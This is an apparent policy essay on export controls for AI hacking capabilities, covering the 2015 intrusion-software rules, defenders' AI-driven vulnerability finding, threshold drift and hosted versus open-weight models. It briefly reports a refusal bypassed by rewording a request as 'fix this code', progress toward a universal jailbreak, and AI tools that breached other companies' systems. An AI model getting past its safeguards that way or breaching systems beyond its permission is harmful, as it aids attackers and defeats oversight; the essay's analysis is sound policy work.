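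Katie Moussouris, then chief policy officer of the bug bounty company HackerOne, worried that a researcher who waited three months or more for a licence might lose the bounty. She also expected researchers to hold back even where the rule did not apply, because they felt threatened by it.

The predictions about reporting flaws were weaker. SC Magazine wrote in 2016 that an American researcher would need a licence before telling a foreign company about a flaw in its software. BIS had said that only accompanying instructions on how to develop an exploit would need one. *Cyber-Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States* (Lichtenbaum, Addis and Hindin, 2019) mentions another scenario from the public comments, in which the victim of an attack needs a licence before a foreign specialist can examine the infected device. That prediction was probably wrong too, because BIS had left malware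 itself uncontrolled.

### What happened where the controls were in force

The best-documented harm occurred in Japan. In September 2015 HP withdrew from Mobile Pwn2Own, a contest in Tokyo where researchers win prizes for breaking into phones. In *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12): PWN2OWN Mobile first casualty of Wassenaar*, the contest's organiser, Ruiu (2015), attributed the withdrawal to HP's concerns about the Japanese version of the controls. HP's Zero Day Initiative bought every flaw contestants demonstrated and immediately passed the details to the manufacturer. Jewel Timpe, a senior manager at HP, told Threatpost that there was no clear way to get licences that fast. HP reportedly spent more than a million dollars on legal advice, a figure that Ruiu insisted was right but Timpe would not confirm.

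The damage was limited. Ruiu planned to hold the contest anyway and looked for new sponsors. In August 2017 the Zero Day Initiative announced that it would run the event in Tokyo that November, with more than $500,000 in prizes (Gorenc, 2017, *Mobile Pwn2Own 2017 Returns to Tokyo*). The Wassenaar states did not revise the controls until December, so the organisers had apparently found a way to work with the original wording.

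HP had also sponsored the contest's Vancouver edition in spring 2015 and expected to return the next year. Ruiu and Timpe said Canada's implementation was much clearer than Japan's. Since the two countries had agreed to the same Wassenaar text, much of HP's problem seems to have come from Japanese procedure.

European experience also suggests that the milder form of the controls was tolerable. They took effect across the European Union on 31 December 2014, almost seven months before the American comment period closed. If they had badly damaged European security companies, American objectors would have had every reason to tell BIS, yet Lichtenbaum and colleagues describe commenters presenting hypothetical scenarios. A clear European example of harm is the Northumbria student whose ethics board censored a dissertation, although the controls probably did not require the board to do so.

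This is weak evidence about what the American rule would have done, because Europe kept the exemption for retail products and Britain read the entries narrowly. Some harm would also leave no record, such as when a researcher decides not to share a technique.

### What defenders do with AI models

Defenders have used AI to find many software flaws, and not only with restricted models. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 to the public in February 2026, Anthropic used it to find more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026).

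Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that about 50 partners had used the model to find over 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Anthropic itself used it to find a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, that would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities that it fixed in Firefox 150. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* reports that Opus 4.6 had helped Mozilla find 22 in Firefox 148.

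#### Far more reports than patches

Fixing the flaws has gone much more slowly, at least in open-source software, where the people who write the patches are often volunteers. A high- or critical-severity bug found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report bugs less quickly. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the company's count for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated it:

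| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to open-source projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. In May Anthropic said the number of patches was low partly because it was still early in the 90 days that maintainers customarily get before a flaw is published. In June the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the data suspicious and criticised the company for withholding details. Timing no longer explains why so many of the older reports remain open. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60 per cent of those flaws would still be open. Maintainers may have fixed some silently without Anthropic noticing, and others may be false alarms,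 since Anthropic sent more than half of its reports without an independent check.

Companies that own their code can patch it faster than open-source maintainers can. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a tool called Claude Security, its business customers used Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. They used a weaker model but patched more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had by November. For many defenders, having someone available to fix the code seems to matter more than having the best model to search it.

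OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the company's programme of the same name, in which security engineers review the model's findings and help maintainers with patches. In the first week, the engineers submitted 64 proposed code changes and filed 51 issues across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026).

#### Proofs instead of patches

A mathematical proof can show that a program has no flaws of a certain kind, whereas a patch removes one flaw. Writing such proofs used to take experts years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, published in October 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs in the libraries. One proof shows that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory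 error on any input up to a set size.

A proof guarantees only the stated property, so an attacker could still exploit a different kind of mistake, but the guarantee does not weaken when attackers get better models. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that if AI makes proofs easy enough to produce, defenders may no longer depend on patching each flaw before someone exploits it. A restriction that interrupted this work would therefore harm defenders for longer than one that delayed a few patches.

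### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October the maintainers of PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had found them in audits using OpenAI and Google models. At least one let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. OpenAI said that frontier AI had found the problem before attackers did (Constantin 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

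Attacks on the PHP flaws may have begun before the patches were released. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the patches (InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026)), but Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that the reports of early attacks do not hold up. Ferreira (2026) reported in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that the maintainers had known about the underlying bug for two years.

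Daubois (2026) explains in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* that the exploit turned an out-of-memory error into a way to run code. The audits may therefore have helped more by showing how dangerous the bug was than by finding it. Under a rule that allowed AI to search for flaws but not to write exploits, the researchers might have produced only another crash report, which the maintainers could have left for another two years.

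The researchers and a few companies had agreed to keep the flaws secret until 22 October. On 20 October screenshots of an exploit tool leaked, and a security company publicly confirmed that the flaws were real, so PHP released the fixes a day early. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported that mass activity by attackers began shortly after the release and that many servers ran outdated versions of PHP. Even so, five days later the only successful attacks known to SC Media UK were on decoy servers that a researcher had set up.

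By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. It is hard to tell, because the lack of mass break-ins could mean either that the flaws were difficult to exploit or that the rush to patch worked. Either way, defenders with access to strong models got a very widespread flaw fixed before attackers did much with it.

### What the June shutdown cost defenders

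Three days after Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, roughly 100 security professionals, including Moussouris and the chief executive of the security company Sophos, published an open letter asking the government to reverse its order. They wrote that it had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. Their expertise makes the warning worth taking seriously, but it was a prediction, and the shutdown does not seem to have caused any documented breach or delayed patch.

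The immediate harm was probably small, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and its safeguards sent most security questions to the older Opus 4.8, which stayed online. In *SANS Threat Analysis Rundown in Review* (O'Connor, 2026), the security researcher Thomas Roccia describes getting Fable's help with a scanner for dark-web sites only by showing it harmless fragments, such as the code that runs several scans at once. Security teams that lost Fable 5 therefore lost better help with programming more than better help with hacking.

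Partners using Mythos 5 lost more, since it had fewer safeguards. Mythos Preview had found the 10,000 serious vulnerabilities that *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an opinion piece, wrongly attributes to the model the order took away. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that access to all its other models would continue, so the partners could presumably keep using Mythos Preview.

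Foreign users complained loudest. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), the British MP Tom Tugendhat said that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight while doing vital research. This is the most specific claim of harm to allied organisations, but it includes no mention of security work, and any research they were doing with Fable 5 was at most three days old. A spokesman for the European Commission said that such measures should not discriminate against partners.

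Peter Swire, a professor at Georgia Tech and former White House adviser, told Scientific American that a longer restriction on allies would also hurt the United States. Attackers can break into an overseas partner and move from there into American systems. "If major European banks go down, that hurts the United States," Swire said.

The longer-lasting effect may be on how security teams plan. O'Connor now advises them to keep a list of the models they depend on and have a replacement ready for each. That takes time and money, although a sensible team would want backups for ordinary outages too.

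### The case for giving defenders a head start

Anthropic itself restricted Mythos Preview two months before the government restricted anything. It reasoned that other companies would soon have equally capable models, and that nobody yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. If important defenders got the model first, they could fix many flaws before attackers had the means to find them.

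This is a serious argument, and slow patching strengthens it. A patch protects only those who install it, and releasing it can help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Anthropic's security researchers note that a large share of real-world harm comes from publicly known flaws that only some users have patched. Giving everyone a model that writes exploits quickly would make the delay between a patch's release and its installation more dangerous. InfoQ reported that when the PHP fixes came out, operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all and where to get the update.

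How long the head start lasts depends on the skill. There may be almost no head start in finding ordinary flaws. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 in the Amazon report. According to VulnCheck, some maintainers had fixed flaws before Anthropic reported them, and the company AISLE had already found and fixed one in OpenSSL. If other defenders can find the same flaws independently, attackers probably can too.

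The lead over open-weight models is longer for complete attacks. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had completed it more often. The estimate that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones suggests that open-weight models might take roughly seven months at most to catch up.

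#### Lead, patching time and lost access

A small calculation shows how these things interact. Suppose defenders have a strong model and attackers will get an equally strong one after a certain number of days, which is the lead. Defenders beat the attackers to a flaw only if they find it early enough to write the patch and install it before the lead runs out. So the number of days on which searching is useful is:

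*useful days = lead − time to patch and install − days of lost access*

If the result is negative, there are no useful days. The numbers below are illustrative. The lead is either 210 days, about seven months, or a pessimistic 60 days. A fast fix takes 30 days, with two weeks to write the patch and about two more to install it. A slow fix takes 135 days, with 90 for the patch and 45 for installation, the periods on which the industry's disclosure customs are based. The shutdown lasts 18 days and falls early in the lead.

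| Lead | Time to patch and install | Useful days without a shutdown | Useful days with a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 days | 30 days | 180 | 162 |
| 210 days | 135 days | 75 | 57 |
| 60 days | 30 days | 30 | 12 |
| 60 days | 135 days | 0 | 0 |

A shutdown takes away the largest share of defenders' useful time when the lead is short and they can patch just quickly enough to use it. In the third row, they lose 60 per cent of that time. In the last row they lose none, but only because they were already too slow to benefit from the lead.

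The table leaves out what the shutdown might achieve. Suppose attackers would have broken Fable 5's safeguards after 60 days and gained the full skill of Mythos 5. Suppose also that the developer can repair the safeguards during an 18-day shutdown, so that attackers must wait 210 days for a rival model. If patching takes 30 days, the shutdown raises defenders' useful days from 30 to 162 and is worth it. But if the bypass gives attackers only what they could already get from weaker models, defenders had a 210-day lead anyway, and the shutdown only reduces their useful days from 180 to 162.

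The judgement about June depends mostly on how much the bypass would help an attacker. Anthropic's tests suggest that the one in the Amazon report would help very little. The Amazon researchers had got past a refusal by asking the model to "fix this code" instead of to review it for security issues. However, SiliconANGLE also reported that the AI Security Institute had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. Within a few hours its team got malicious answers to single questions, and after two more days it could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps. An official who knew of both results could reasonably have worried about the institute's progress even if the Amazon bypass was trivial.

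This still does not justify cutting off the vetted partners. If Commerce had restricted only Fable 5 while Anthropic repaired it, defenders with Mythos 5 would have kept their access throughout, and attackers would not have gained any time.

The calculation probably overstates the loss for open-source software. On 22 May maintainers already had 1,499 reported flaws not known to be patched, more than a year's work at three a day, so an 18-day pause in finding new ones would hardly have slowed them down. The pause would have mattered more to a company such as Cloudflare, which searches its own systems and can fix what it finds.

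### Who stays outside the vetted programmes

A head start helps only the defenders who get it and the people they write patches for. Project Glasswing began with about 50 partners and later added roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. These partners maintain software that billions of people use, so their patches reach many people outside the programme. But nobody in the programme will look for flaws in the booking system that a small clinic paid a local programmer to write.

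Small firms have some alternatives, such as Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals use the company's public models without some of the safeguards against hacking. But those models are weaker than Mythos 5, and getting good results from a weaker model takes more engineering. O'Connor and Roccia argue that a well-designed system of tools and instructions around an older model can already do serious vulnerability research. Large security companies and capable attackers can both build such a system. A small team that relied on the best model to save it that work would lose the most from a restriction.

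Volunteers who maintain open-source software may benefit from a vetted programme without being members, because its partners send them bug reports, but every report also gives them more work. Programmes that help them write patches are probably worth more to them than access to a stronger model.

Foreign researchers are the most exposed to restrictions because their access can depend on another country's government. When the Commerce Department lifted the restriction, Anthropic and the US government were still discussing access to Mythos 5 for Anthropic's international partners. Foreign researchers could use Chinese models in the meantime. Zhipu AI (Z.ai) launched GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and cited the shutdown as proof that customers could not rely on American models.

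Switching has its own risks for a security team. A company that uses Zhipu's cloud service sends its data to a firm that Chinese law can compel to cooperate with state intelligence. Running the open weights on its own computers avoids this. But Roccia and O'Connor point out that Chinese models may refuse to discuss topics sensitive to the Chinese government, so an attacker could stop a defender's model from analysing malware by putting text on such a topic inside it.

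## Does the scope of such a control stay where it was set?

How much defenders lose depends on how many products a control covers, and that number can change long after a government has settled the wording. Definitional drift is a change in what a rule covers that nobody formally decided on. It has three causes:

- **Change of purpose:** a government uses the rule for a different problem from the one that prompted it.
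- **Wider reading:** officials apply the same words to more things.
- **Moving technology:** the words and their interpretation stay the same while the products change.

Each cause needs its own remedy. A clear statement of purpose may stop a government from reusing a rule for something else, but it won't stop more products from exceeding a numerical limit every year.

### From spyware to testing tools

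The intrusion software controls began as a response to sales of spyware to repressive governments. Their purpose was already shifting before the states agreed on a text, since Britain used "offensive cyber tools" as its working title for the products. Ruohonen and Kimppa, drawing on work by McKune and Deibert, explain that once policymakers thought about cyber weapons, arms-style export controls were the next logical step. Spyware was a human-rights problem mainly because of who was buying it, but people tend to think of a weapon as dangerous in anyone's hands. Thinking about weapons changed which products seemed relevant, because an exploit looks much more like a weapon than like surveillance equipment.

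In May 2015, BIS read the entries more widely, writing that they included penetration-testing products and proprietary research on vulnerabilities. It copied the definition but changed how people should read the entries that relied on it. Ruohonen and Kimppa are therefore wrong that BIS altered the definition, but they are right that the vulnerability trade and the makers of offensive security tools were brought into a dispute that had started with surveillance.

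The American rule never took effect, so the scope drifted between stages of rule-making. International security had been an official purpose from the start, so BIS did not invent it. British officials read nearly the same text narrowly, which suggests that the wider American reading was avoidable.

#### The vocabulary

Ruohonen and Kimppa warn of a "risk of escalation", in which controls on state surveillance spread to industry and civil society, and they put much of the blame on imprecise terms. They drew a diagram of the main concepts in the Wassenaar list and the American proposal, and found the connections so unclear that they suggested linking every concept to every other. For example, it is unclear whether fuzzing (testing a program with unusual inputs) counts as reverse engineering. They also note that payment card industry rules require offensive security testing, so a broad reading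 of the controls could bring a company's legal duties into conflict.

Some of their examples stretch the definition too far. They suggest that it covers intrusion detection software and note that a firewall extracts data from a network. But the definition also requires that intrusion software evade monitoring or defeat a protection, which a firewall is not designed to do. A licensing officer could easily make the same mistake, which in a way supports their case.

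They recommend terms already in use among computer scientists and the security industry, which "intrusion software" was not. They also speculate, offering little evidence, that governments liked the obscure term because a plainer one would have drawn attention to their own hacking.

Changes in technology can narrow what a fixed definition covers as well as widen it. Part of the intrusion software definition concerns programs that make a device run "externally provided instructions". Ruohonen and Kimppa think the flaws that allow this have probably become less common, because programmers use safer languages and more of today's flaws are in websites.

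#### Encryption

Ruohonen and Kimppa compare the intrusion software dispute with the earlier one over encryption. In 1998 the Wassenaar states controlled "strong" encryption, defined by key length, and exempted shorter keys at the request of the United States and its technology industry. Researchers then showed that many of the weaker methods were insecure. Ordinary businesses needed secure encryption, so a growing number of them needed controlled products, even though the threshold had not changed.

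Governments responded by relaxing the controls. The European Union abolished them for trade within the union in 2000, and the United States soon did the same for exports to the EU's fifteen members and several other countries. Ruohonen and Kimppa see a similar pattern in Wassenaar meetings from 2000 to 2015, where states added controls on new technologies while loosening others. Controls therefore do not always keep growing, at least when states review them regularly.

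### One threshold over two years

A limit on computing power is the closest AI equivalent to a limit on key length. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". The Act is not an export control, but its threshold has existed long enough to show how a fixed number works over time.

Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models that had probably reached this level by the middle of 2025. One of them, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training. Sorting the other 32 by release date gives these running totals:

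| Released by | At least 10<sup>25</sup> operations | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|
| End of June 2023 | 1 | 0 |
| End of June 2024 | about 14 | 0 |
| End of June 2025 | 32 | at least 2 |

In June 2023, the only model above the lower threshold was OpenAI's GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Two years later, the same threshold covered 32 models from twelve developers, including Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3, which generate video and would be useless for writing an exploit.

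The threshold also missed capable models. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and programming tests, but Epoch AI's list includes only o1. R1 was also better at programming than GPT-4, which the threshold still covered.

These counts are rough because many developers do not publish how much computing power they used. Epoch AI estimated some of it from benchmark scores, and when it tested the method on models with known figures, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Qwen-2.5 72B above the threshold, at 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models were above the threshold. Developers know their own figures, so the uncertainty mainly affects anyone trying to check on them.

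Raising the threshold only delays growth in the number of models above it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, as the first model above 10<sup>26</sup>. It projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 depending on investment and other conditions, and over 200 by the start of 2030. For the lower threshold, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to either cope with many models or keep raising the threshold.

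#### The same number for a new purpose

The American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations began in a reporting rule in an executive order of October 2023. In January 2025 BIS also used it in a rule on exports of model weights, as the law firm Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. That rule would have banned exports of the weights of models above the threshold to countries such as China and Russia. In most other countries, only companies based in the United States or certain allied countries could have stored them, under strict security conditions.

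A threshold that is good enough for deciding who must file a report may be too crude for deciding who can export a product. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025 and the rule in May, so nobody found out how well the threshold would have worked for exports.

#### China's parameter figure

China's draft catalogue counts parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, instead of operations. Chan (2026) reports in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that China could restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are already above that.

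This figure will probably age in the same way, as developers build more models that exceed it. A developer that wants to avoid a licence could also stop at 1.9 trillion parameters. The figure is also a weak measure of hacking ability, since GLM-5.3 far outscored GLM-5.2 at writing exploits with presumably about the same number of parameters.

The ministries seem to have anticipated some of this, because China could also restrict a model with certain "world-leading" capabilities, which could include a small but very capable one. Whether a developer's model could be restricted on this basis also depends on what everyone else has built.

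### Tests that move by themselves

DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the draft as aimed at "top-ranked" models. A large advantage of a test based on rank is that it keeps the number of covered models manageable, since a rule for the top ten would always cover ten. Epoch AI projected that 235 models would exceed a fixed threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations by 2030, but that only about 11 models released that year would use more than a tenth of the computing power of the largest.

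To see what this would mean for developers, suppose a rule covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power of the largest model so far. Epoch AI's figures show how it would have worked in February 2025:

1. At the start of the month, the largest estimate was for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The line was therefore at 5.0 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and the rule covered both GPT-4 and GPT-4o.
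2. xAI released Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The line rose to 4.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and both OpenAI models dropped out although OpenAI had changed neither.
3. Later that month Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about 3.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The rule never covered it.

A control based on a ranking can also expand to cover weaker models. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, a top-ten rule that counted only available models could have brought in two weaker models from other companies. Their developers would have needed licences because a competitor had withdrawn its products.

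Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose of the control. A government that wants to protect a technological lead only needs to control models near the frontier, but one worried about hackers has no reason to ignore GPT-4o because xAI has released a larger model, since GPT-4o can still do as much harm as before. China seems to have both aims. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions both competition with Washington and the ministry's concern about AI that writes malicious software.

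In the American discussion, the Center for American Progress uses a similar phrase. It describes covered frontier models as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and calls this a moving benchmark. The phrase is not in the executive order. It would be hard to apply as law, because "today" could mean either the day the law took effect or the day of the assessment. On the first reading, nearly every new model would eventually qualify. On the second, a model could qualify in March but not in June, so a developer planning an autumn release would have to guess whether its model would be covered.

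### When a benchmark wears out

A benchmark score measures the skill itself, so it should stay useful longer than a count of operations. But models eventually get nearly everything right on a benchmark. Mythos 5 already scores 88.4% on the test of writing Firefox exploits, so even a far better model could score at most 11.6 points higher.

Officials would then need a harder test, and choosing one means setting the scope of the control again, because a score of 50% on the new test would have no fixed relation to 50% on the old one. If they kept the old test, its threshold would cover more and more models, including ones well behind the leaders.

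Under the Federal Register text of the June order, agencies must "develop and maintain" their benchmarking process, so they can presumably replace tests that are no longer useful. But the process is classified, and a developer might learn of a change only when the National Security Agency (NSA) designates its model.

The NSA's director also both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, two jobs that are usually better kept apart. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out this overlap and the lack of outside validation to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess the process. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. Their assessment would give some protection against a wider reading without revealing the test,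 although the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors.

### Have the American measures widened?

The administration still describes the measures as being about cybersecurity. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the order's aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure and American leadership in AI. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported in August that the finished tests were voluntary and would measure the hacking capabilities of the most advanced American models. The official did not say which metrics the government would use.

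There is also some evidence of narrowing. The law firm A&O Shearman says earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days with a model, and it attributes the cut to 30 days to a compromise between the administration's security and anti-regulation factions. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift from the 2023 order's broader AI safety concerns to security against threats such as cyberattacks. Government testing of new models also predates 2026, since the Service notes that earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave a Commerce Department agency access to "major new models" before and after release.

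Critics on the left and right think the supposedly voluntary programme has turned out to be a system of preapproval. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, made this argument on 26 June, citing the shutdown of Fable 5 and the limited release of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress makes much the same case. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) sees less of a change, because it considers the order a continuation of the administration's habit of governing through broad executive discretion.

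These critics mostly show that the review has become harder to refuse, not that it now covers more subjects. A compulsory test could still cover only hacking. While trying to get its models back, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to models that advance capabilities "relevant to national security", which could easily include biology. This is the best evidence that the review has widened, but it is one company's promise and does not show what officials test for.

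Outsiders cannot settle the question while the framework is secret. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the models the framework covers as an unknown. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, so the two sources are not independent. Protect Democracy, a campaigning group, is suing to enforce its request for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

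A cyber test may become a general review of leading models even if officials never change its purpose, since each new one is likely to exceed a fixed threshold. The order does not limit the government's tests to hacking once a developer submits a model. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may face "more probing questions" about their models' design and training data.

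The government may also have good reasons to test for more than skill. It finished the tests days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their own AI tools had breached other companies' systems. A score for exploit writing would not show whether a model is likely to breach systems when nobody wants it to. Testing for that would probably be a sensible change of purpose.

### Review dates and delisting

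Some drift in scope is useful, because a fixed list can quickly go out of date. The letter of 12 June named only two products, so its scope could hardly drift, but officials had to make a separate request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6. A rule written in general terms would have applied to both companies.

China presents changes to its catalogue as normal. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the draft as part of the commerce ministry's routine management of technology trade. The draft adds 14 items to the prohibited list and 26 to the restricted one. The plans may have narrowed, since AsiaOne reports that in July Chinese authorities had discussed restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, but the October draft does not restrict access through apps and websites.

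Drift in a control's scope does the most damage when nobody has to notice or defend it, and a review clause can force someone to do both. The Wassenaar states' annual reviews do remove some entries, such as the one on underwater lights, but Ruohonen and Kimppa warn that changes to such systems are difficult to reverse. AI can also change a lot in a year. If cyber capabilities double every four months, as the British government has estimated, they grow eightfold between annual meetings.

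The June order has no review or expiry date. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to make any presidential power to restrict a model temporary, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. The threshold itself could also expire every six months unless officials published how many models it covered and explained why those models still needed controlling. Under that rule, officials renewing a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in mid-2024 would have had to explain why the number of models covered had grown from one to about 14. A year later, they would have had to justify covering three video generators. But a useful control might lapse because officials were busy or a company lobbied well.

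China's promise to remove technologies that are no longer advanced makes sense for protecting a lead. It fits malicious code generation less well, because an old technique can still do harm. A better test for delisting there is whether attackers can already get something equally good elsewhere, in which case the licence protects nobody. The Commerce Department released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 much faster than any Wassenaar review could have, but without published criteria the next developer to receive such a letter will not know how to get its model released.

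## Is access to a model easier to control than copies of a hacking tool?

A licence requirement does little good if attackers can get the same thing without a licence. BIS had this problem in 2015, because it wanted to control tools and know-how that thousands of people in many countries already had, and anyone could download Metasploit for free. The developer of a hosted AI model keeps the weights on its own servers and can refuse or cut off any customer. Controls on AI could therefore work much better than the intrusion software controls did, but only while attackers have no equally good open-weight model. In August 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which is good enough at writing exploits that attackers may now have such a model.

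### What licensing did to the spyware trade

The intrusion software controls were better suited to spyware vendors than to researchers, because there were few vendors and they stayed in touch with their customers. Even so, the results depended heavily on the officials who issued the licences.

After the European controls took effect, Italy's economic development ministry gave Hacking Team a global licence, which let it sell its spyware to a long list of countries without applying each time. The ministry withdrew the licence in spring 2016, and Hacking Team had to apply separately for each sale outside the European Union. This was a real restriction, but it came about nine months after leaked emails had revealed the company's customers. The ministry may have been responding to the publicity more than to anything it had learned from licensing. The business survived, and in 2019 a new owner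 merged it into Memento Labs, which went on selling spyware.

In 2023, German prosecutors charged four former FinFisher executives with selling surveillance software to Turkey without a licence. They alleged that the company had disguised the sale by routing it through Bulgaria. FinFisher was already insolvent. Israel's defence ministry licensed NSO Group's exports of its Pegasus spyware, and some buyers used it against journalists and dissidents.

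Licensing gave governments power over particular companies when they chose to use it. Whether licensing reduced the amount of spyware in use is much less clear, because the trade is secretive and customers could look for a vendor in a more permissive country.

### What a host can do that a toolmaker cannot

Suppose a company that sells a penetration-testing framework discovers that a customer is a front for a criminal group. The company can stop sending updates, but the group keeps a working copy. If the group had been using a hosted model, the model's developer could close the group's account, and the group would keep only the answers it had already received. The developer might also have a record of the group's requests, which could help it warn the victims.

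Anthropic detected the Chinese espionage campaign of September 2025 because the attackers were using its own service. But they had already targeted roughly 30 organisations, so a company that hosts a model may not detect misuse in time, even when it is able to see it.

A developer can also give different customers different versions of a model. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws. A toolmaker can choose its buyers too, but it can't add a safeguard to copies it has already sold. When Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 in June, it applied to every user as soon as the model became available again.

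A government can also change its mind more easily about restricting a hosted model. Anthropic could restore Fable 5 to everyone the day after Commerce lifted its restriction. A government can lift a licence requirement on a downloadable tool just as quickly, but it cannot impose one on copies already abroad.

The June letter benefited little from this flexibility, because a host can exclude particular people only if it already knows who its customers are. For a mass-market product, that could mean collecting citizenship data from a huge number of people with no interest in hacking. It is much more reasonable to ask the organisations that want the least protected version for identification.

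The drawback of easy enforcement is that it gives a government less reason to find out beforehand whether a restriction is a good idea. In 2015, BIS could not have made its proposal work without the cooperation of thousands of researchers and companies, many of whom publicly told it that the rule was unworkable. In 2026, Commerce needed the cooperation of only one company and got it within hours.

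### How attackers can get around a host

An attacker can steal a vetted customer's account or buy access from a reseller who doesn't vet buyers. In both cases the developer sees a legitimate customer's name. An attacker can also use an ordinary account and try to get past the safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute tried to get past Fable 5's safeguards and made progress towards a universal jailbreak.

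Once a developer notices any of these failures, it can fix them by closing the account, dropping the reseller or retraining the classifier. Exploits the attacker already has will keep working until someone patches the flaws, but the attacker can no longer request more from the model.

Someone who steals a model's weights gets a permanent copy that runs without the developer's classifiers or account checks. The files are small enough to move easily. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, so at one byte per parameter it would fill about 320 gigabytes, which would take about 43 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The size of Anthropic's models is not public, but even a model ten times larger than GLM-5.3 would take only about seven hours. Export licensing does not prevent theft, so protection depends on the developer's own security.

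### How capable is GLM-5.3?

Attackers do not need to steal an open-weight model. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but, as Axios reported, held back the weights for two weeks while it worked with vetted security partners and tested and strengthened the model's safety controls. It then released the weights under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to copy, change and redistribute them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic.

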